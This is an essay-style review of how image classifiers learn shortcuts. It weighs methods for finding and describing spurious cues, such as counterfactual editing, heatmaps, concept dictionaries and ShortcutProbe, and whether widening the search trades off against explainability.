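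*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classifier's decision instead of from a direction. Its method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits an image until the classifier changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the feature that defines the class has really changed. For example, the method might edit an image of a blond woman until the classifier answers "not blond". If the edited image shows a woman with brown hair, the classifier has responded to the right feature. If it shows a blond man, the classifier has responded to gender, so the method adds the edited image to the training data with the label "blond", retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

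The teacher can be a person, a second network trained on data without the shortcut, or a program that checks which parts of the image changed. A human teacher needs to know what blond hair looks like but doesn't need to suspect that gender is the shortcut. This is an advantage over OSCAR, which needs the attribute's name from the start.

Since validation images may contain the same shortcut as the training images, Bender and colleagues choose between versions of the classifier by the teacher's verdicts:

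feedback accuracy = edited images accepted by the teacher / all edited images judged

Edited images can show some possible classifier responses that heatmaps can't show well, such as responses to an object's size or position, or to the colour profile of the whole image. They can also show a response to the absence of something, which a heatmap cannot highlight.

Their five datasets include smiling faces with a copyright tag whose opacity depends on the smile, tissue samples from different hospitals, and images of follicles in rat ovaries from a toxicity test. They report that their method outperformed the alternatives on all five. But they compared the methods by accuracy after retraining, and a teacher can correctly reject edited images without working out what the classifier had been using.

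The generator's own biases can also make edited images misleading. If the generator was trained on CelebA, which has few blond men and many men with dark hair, darkening the hair may also make a face look more masculine. A viewer could mistake this for the classifier's shortcut. Making the same edits for an unbiased classifier would help tell the two apart, because changes caused by the generator should appear in both sets of images.

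The second problem affects faint shortcuts, such as a planted pattern or a compression trace. Tiny, meaningless pixel changes can flip a network's prediction, so recent methods for editing images pass the changes through a diffusion model, which removes noise and keeps the result looking like a natural photograph. Faint shortcuts also look like noise, so the diffusion model would probably remove them from the edits, and the viewer would see some other change instead.

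### Shortcuts the viewer does not suspect

Most of these descriptions are easy to interpret when the reader already knows what the shortcut is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations in the harder case where the user doesn't know what to look for. They added artefacts to training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them, then measured how reliably three types of explanation revealed that reliance. The first type highlights image regions, the second measures the model's response to chosen concepts, and the third ranks training images by their relevance to a prediction.

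The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact, especially when it was something like a blurred background. For example, a heatmap may correctly highlight the background, but a viewer who sees trees there will probably conclude that the classifier uses trees. Testing the model's response to a concept doesn't help if nobody thinks to test for blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that methods for highlighting regions could wrongly indicate that a model relied on an artefact. This false alarm is more troubling for an auditor than a missed shortcut, because a highlighted watermark looks like direct proof. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same task, and its title is more positive, stating that some "may be effective". But a measurable difference between the explanations of a biased and an unbiased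 model helps an auditor only if someone can tell what it means.

One way to check a description of a found direction is to give it to someone who hasn't been told the shortcut and ask them to predict which of two new images activates the direction more. The pairs should include unusual combinations, such as a woman with short blond hair and a man with long blond hair, because "hair length", "gender" and "hair colour" lead to different predictions for them.

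## Whether finding more shortcuts means explaining fewer

An auditor can look for shortcuts among directions that people already recognise, or search the whole embedding and try to describe the results afterwards. It may seem that one has to choose between finding more shortcuts and being able to explain them. The argument for such a trade-off has three premises:

1. Classifiers rely on some cues that people can't describe.
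2. A search limited to recognisable directions misses those cues.
3. An unrestricted search can find them.

If all three are true, a wider search can return directions that nobody can explain, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of shortcuts that people can explain. Suppose a restricted search finds eight shortcuts and people can describe all of them. An unrestricted search finds the same eight and twelve more, and people can describe three of the new ones. The share of shortcuts that people can describe falls from 100% to 55%, but the number they can describe rises from eight to eleven. That number would fall only if the wider search missed some of the original eight or returned them in a form that people no longer recognised.

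### Cues that people cannot describe

The examples of hard-to-see cues so far don't quite establish the first premise. Researchers planted the faint patterns and single pixels and could describe them exactly. The traces of race in X-rays have no description, but diagnostic classifiers may not rely on them.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) come closer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change, invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. The researchers changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then labelled the image with that wrong class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". The new training set looked mislabelled to a person, yet a network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test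 images. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that accompany cats in real photographs.

They call such patterns useful but non-robust. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero

A feature f is robust if the average of y·f(x) stays above zero even after an adversary changes every image, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because both lower the loss.

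Ilyas and colleagues consider the objection that a non-robust feature might only be a mixture of a recognisable feature, such as a cat's ears, and noise unrelated to cats. An adversary could then reverse the feature by changing only the noise. But a network that had learned this noise from the relabelled images would do badly on real cats, so the good accuracy of the network trained on those images counts against the objection.

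But these patterns aren't necessarily shortcuts, because they still work on ordinary test images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them. It also describes experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels for two other kinds of adversarial image well above chance. People may therefore be able to partly see some cues that look meaningless.

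A description may also come later. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words for concepts that machines have and people lack. They demonstrated this in language models with one new word that controls the length of a response and another that makes responses more varied. A new word for a visual shortcut would be useful only if people could recognise or measure new cases of it, as they can with "JPEG quality 85". The first premise is therefore safest as a claim about what people can describe now, which is also what matters to an auditor who has to approve or reject a classifier this year.

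### What a restricted search misses

Some methods search only among descriptions. *UNBOX* (2026) refines a text prompt, using only the classifier's output probabilities as feedback, until the prompt describes what most strongly activates a class. This revealed that "daisy" relied on background vegetation and that general scenes of typing activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. Every shortcut found this way comes with a description, but the method can't find a cue that no prompt expresses.

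Other methods apply the restriction after the search. Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis, which doesn't favour recognisable directions, but each component had to be approved by a person, who marked it as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed an object that didn't belong to the class, the five training images consistently showed that object, and the heatmaps mostly avoided the class object. A component that responded to a faint texture would fail the first condition.

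Only 322 of the 10,000 components passed. Most of the rest presumably responded to the class itself. But the procedure has no category for components that nobody could interpret, so the result doesn't show how many of those there were.

The best objection to the second premise is that a larger dictionary might include the missing cues. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues explain why researchers expect this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). A network may represent more features than its embedding has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and a sparse autoencoder with more entries than dimensions could separate them. The theory assumes a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular entries and only a few active entries at a time. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can meet all three conditions without its entries making sense to people.

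They measured this with a score they checked in a user study. A captioning program describes each patch of an image in words. A language model reads the captions and activation levels for five images that strongly activate an entry, and proposes an explanation of what the entry responds to. A language model then uses this explanation to predict the entry's activation on patches from ten other images, five that strongly activate it and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Established measures of interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a dictionary that does well on one of them may still have many entries that people can't interpret.

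The score also depends on captions. An entry that responded only to JPEG compression would probably score badly, because captions describe what a patch shows and rarely how it was saved. An entry with a low score could therefore be responding to a mixture of several cues or to a single cue that captions miss.

A larger dictionary can cover more, but perhaps only by including entries that nobody recognises, which would make it a less restricted search. Adding entries can also split a shortcut across several concepts. On coloured digits, Vitry and colleagues found that adding many more concepts did not substantially improve the match with colour, plausibly because the factorisation split colour in this way.

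### What an unrestricted search returns

Zheng and colleagues support the third premise most directly. They write that representing shortcuts as vectors can "in theory capture any spurious bias", including one that depends on certain pixels. This is plausible for any cue that is encoded along some direction in the embedding. But training still has to find that direction, which is harder for a faint cue.

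An unrestricted search may also return a mixture that looks nameless only because it is mixed. Suppose a classifier relies on water, a watermark and some third cue, and the search returns the direction

v = 0.60 × water + 0.48 × watermark + 0.64 × remainder

where the three parts are perpendicular directions of length 1. The images that activate v most might include some lakes and some watermarks and seem to have nothing in common. Yet water and watermark account for 59% of its squared length (0.36 + 0.23), so a dictionary with entries for both would explain more than half of it.

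The explained part may still matter less to the prediction than the remainder does. If the head has a weight of 1 on water, 1 on the watermark and 3 on the remainder, one step along v changes the score by 0.60 + 0.48 + 1.92 = 3.00, and the unnamed remainder accounts for 64% of the effect. To explain a direction, an auditor therefore has to test separately whether the remainder affects the prediction. The explanation also has to be short, because a dictionary with more entries than the embedding has dimensions can usually reproduce any direction exactly by combining enough entries.

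*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes a numerical measure of interpretability and a method for finding interpretable features in activation space. A method like this might break a mixture into recognisable parts, but different measures of interpretability disagree, so the parts it finds may depend on the measure used.

Mixtures could also reduce the number of shortcuts that a wider search explains, as well as the share. A dictionary might have returned water and the watermark separately, and an auditor would have recognised both. The unrestricted search combined the same two cues in one confusing direction. Running both searches on the same classifier would avoid this loss.

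### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that no method could find more shortcuts without leaving more of them unexplained. Ilyas and colleagues come closest to defending it. They write that explanations both meaningful to people and faithful to a model can't be pursued independently of how the model is trained. If a network relies on patterns that people can't recognise, an explanation that shows only recognisable patterns leaves out part of what the network does.

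But the same argument suggests that training the network differently could help. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training often makes image features easier for people to interpret, although this doesn't hold for some other kinds of data. A network trained this way may have fewer cues that people can't name. It may also be less accurate, since *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that removing non-robust features from the training data made networks less accurate on natural images.

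Using an adversarially trained network only for the search doesn't avoid the problem. Neuhaus and colleagues searched one and showed that ordinary ImageNet classifiers shared most of the spurious features they found. But their search would miss a cue that only the ordinary classifiers use, because the network they searched would have no component for it.

A more modest claim is that the trade-off holds for present methods, which fits how researchers have designed them. Zheng and colleagues say that accurately identifying shortcut features takes domain knowledge and interpretation techniques, and that they "circumvent this" by working with prediction shortcuts. Dictionary-based methods have narrower coverage, but people can inspect their entries. This division may reflect what each group of researchers wanted to build. Someone could still try to describe ShortcutProbe's subspace afterwards,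 as the paper does with its galleries for Waterbirds and CelebA.

The third possibility is that finding shortcuts and describing them are two steps that don't conflict. Neuhaus and colleagues' method already works this way, although its second step discards whatever people can't describe. Vitry and colleagues also present their concepts as a way both to audit a classifier and to correct it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* gives this view some support, reporting that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a model relies on a spurious signal, even one not known in advance.

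An auditor could keep the undescribed directions on a separate list, which would leave the described ones unaffected and the others available for testing and removal. The share of explained directions could still fall, but that is a poor reason to search less widely, because a narrower search leaves the same shortcuts in the classifier, unreported.

### Why published scores do not settle it

One possible test of the trade-off is to compare ShortcutProbe, which searches without a dictionary, with the concept removal of Vitry and colleagues, which uses one. The table shows the worst-group accuracies of both. The error reductions and the last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

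| | ShortcutProbe | Concept removal |
|---|---|---|
| Network for Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Network for CelebA | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Change to the classifier | New head | None, only to its activations |
| Waterbirds, before and after | 80.3% → 90.8% | 45.9% → 63.8% |
| CelebA, before and after | 45.6% → 83.4% | 43.4% → 53.8% |
| Reduction in worst-group error, Waterbirds | 53% | 33% |
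| Reduction in worst-group error, CelebA | 69% | 18% |
| Lead over the closest comparison, Waterbirds | 0.5 points | 20.1 points |
| Lead over the closest comparison, CelebA | 11.2 points | 8.4 points |

On Waterbirds, concept removal gained more points, but ShortcutProbe removed a larger share of the errors and ended with higher accuracy. These results can't show which search was better because the methods started with different networks and accuracies. The smaller network, which started at 45.9%, had more errors to correct, but its embedding may also have been less useful for correcting them.

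The comparison on CelebA looks fairer because both methods start from a ResNet-50 with similar accuracy. But only ShortcutProbe retrains the head, and retraining alone could account for much of its gain. The last two rows of the table are meant to remove such effects by comparing ShortcutProbe with last-layer retraining on class labels, and concept removal with the removal of random concepts. In these rows, the order of the two methods reverses on Waterbirds, and their results are close on CelebA, although the random control there is unreliable. The two comparisons also measure different things, so they don't give a fair ranking either.

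Vitry and colleagues acknowledge the differences when they compare concept removal with methods that retrain the classifier. They suggest using concept removal as a diagnosis that takes little compute before deciding whether retraining is worthwhile.

These datasets wouldn't test the trade-off even if the networks and rules were identical, because people can name both backgrounds and gender. A method gets no credit there for finding cues that nobody can name. Zheng and colleagues test ShortcutProbe on known biases and on general changes in the images, but they don't plant a pixel-level cue and check whether the method finds it.

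Adebayo and colleagues provide a measure that such a test could use. Their spurious score takes images that lack the cue and that the network doesn't assign to the cue's class, adds the cue, and counts how often the prediction switches to that class:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / all images tested

They counted a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Their planted cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

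Researchers could test the trade-off by planting a different cue in each of four copies of a dataset: a tag, a blur, a single altered pixel and a faint pattern. They would train the same kind of network on each copy until the scores were similar, then give both searches the same held-out images, including some where the cue misleads the network. They would use the same method to remove the directions each search returned and measure how far the spurious score fell. People who didn't know which cue was present would also try to describe those directions.

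The trade-off would hold for these methods if the unrestricted search dealt with more of the cues but people could describe a smaller share of its directions. If the unrestricted search also made the tag harder to describe than the dictionary did, widening the search would lose explanations that a narrower one provides.

### What a description adds

A description lets someone decide whether the classifier should use the cue. Adebayo and colleagues say this decision ultimately requires domain expertise, and a radiologist can't apply that expertise to a list of 2,048 numbers. If the list turns out to mean "chest drain", the decision is easy. A drain is a poor cue for finding new cases of a collapsed lung, because doctors insert it after they have found the problem. It would be useful for a program that searches old records for treated patients.

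In photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues found that a water jet serves as a cue for both "fireboat" and "fountain". Someone who knows the cue is a water jet can see that it is part of most fountains but incidental to a fireboat, and might want to limit its influence only on "fireboat". Without that description, they could easily remove it from both classes.

A shortcut can be described with a map of the relevant image regions instead of a name. In their paper on OSCAR, Achara and colleagues argue that such a map helps because people can relate the regions to domain knowledge. A map that highlights where a drain enters the chest, for example, could be enough for a radiologist to guess the cue.

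A description also helps to repair the data. A hospital that knows about the drain can collect X-rays taken before treatment, so that the training set includes collapsed lungs without drains. An unnamed direction can help with some of the repair. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that sorting training images by how strongly they contain a component would make it faster to find and relabel the affected ones, though the work would still be considerable. But sorting doesn't show the hospital where to find images that break the pattern, and its collection may have none.

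A precise description matters most when checking the repair. If researchers know the cue is a drain, they can add one to an X-ray, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the prediction still switches. With only a direction, they can move the embedding along it and check that the new head no longer responds, but the repair could pass that test even if the drain still affected the prediction through another direction.

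### Acting without a description

Suppose a hospital finds that its pneumonia classifier makes far more mistakes at a second site. The hospital removes an unnamed direction from the classifier. The repaired classifier makes fewer mistakes on scans from the second site that weren't used in the repair, and its accuracy at the first site stays the same. The hospital has good reason to use it at the second site, even if nobody ever learns what the direction represented. Waiting for a description would leave patients there with the worse classifier.

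The repair is also quick. On Waterbirds, Zheng and colleagues report that training took 210 seconds with ShortcutProbe, compared with 1,440 with JTT and 162 with last-layer retraining.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, go further and correct the network without identifying a shortcut. They note that shortcuts are hard to diagnose because models may use features that people can't notice. For a photograph of a goose, their method searches for the regions whose removal most increases the network's preference for another class, such as "coot". It replaces these regions with blurred or averaged content and trains the network on the altered image, still labelled "goose", so that the network has to use the remaining evidence. With a CLIP network, they report gains of 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R.

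This method covers whichever region decides the answer, so it can treat a goose's neck and the lake behind it in the same way. The network may then use more kinds of evidence, which helps when one of them is missing, but it won't necessarily stop using the lake. A faint pattern across the whole image would also remain wherever the method hadn't covered it.

A drop in measured failures also doesn't show what caused them. In their work on groups of shortcuts, Achara and colleagues point out that a set of failing images may not reveal whether one cue, several cues or a lack of proper evidence is responsible. The hospital's repair might have reduced mistakes at the second site by removing a trace of the scanner, or by correcting for the site having fewer patients with pneumonia. If the hospital then sends the classifier to a third site, the staff can't check whether that site has the same problem,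 because they don't know what to look for. They would have to measure the mistakes again.
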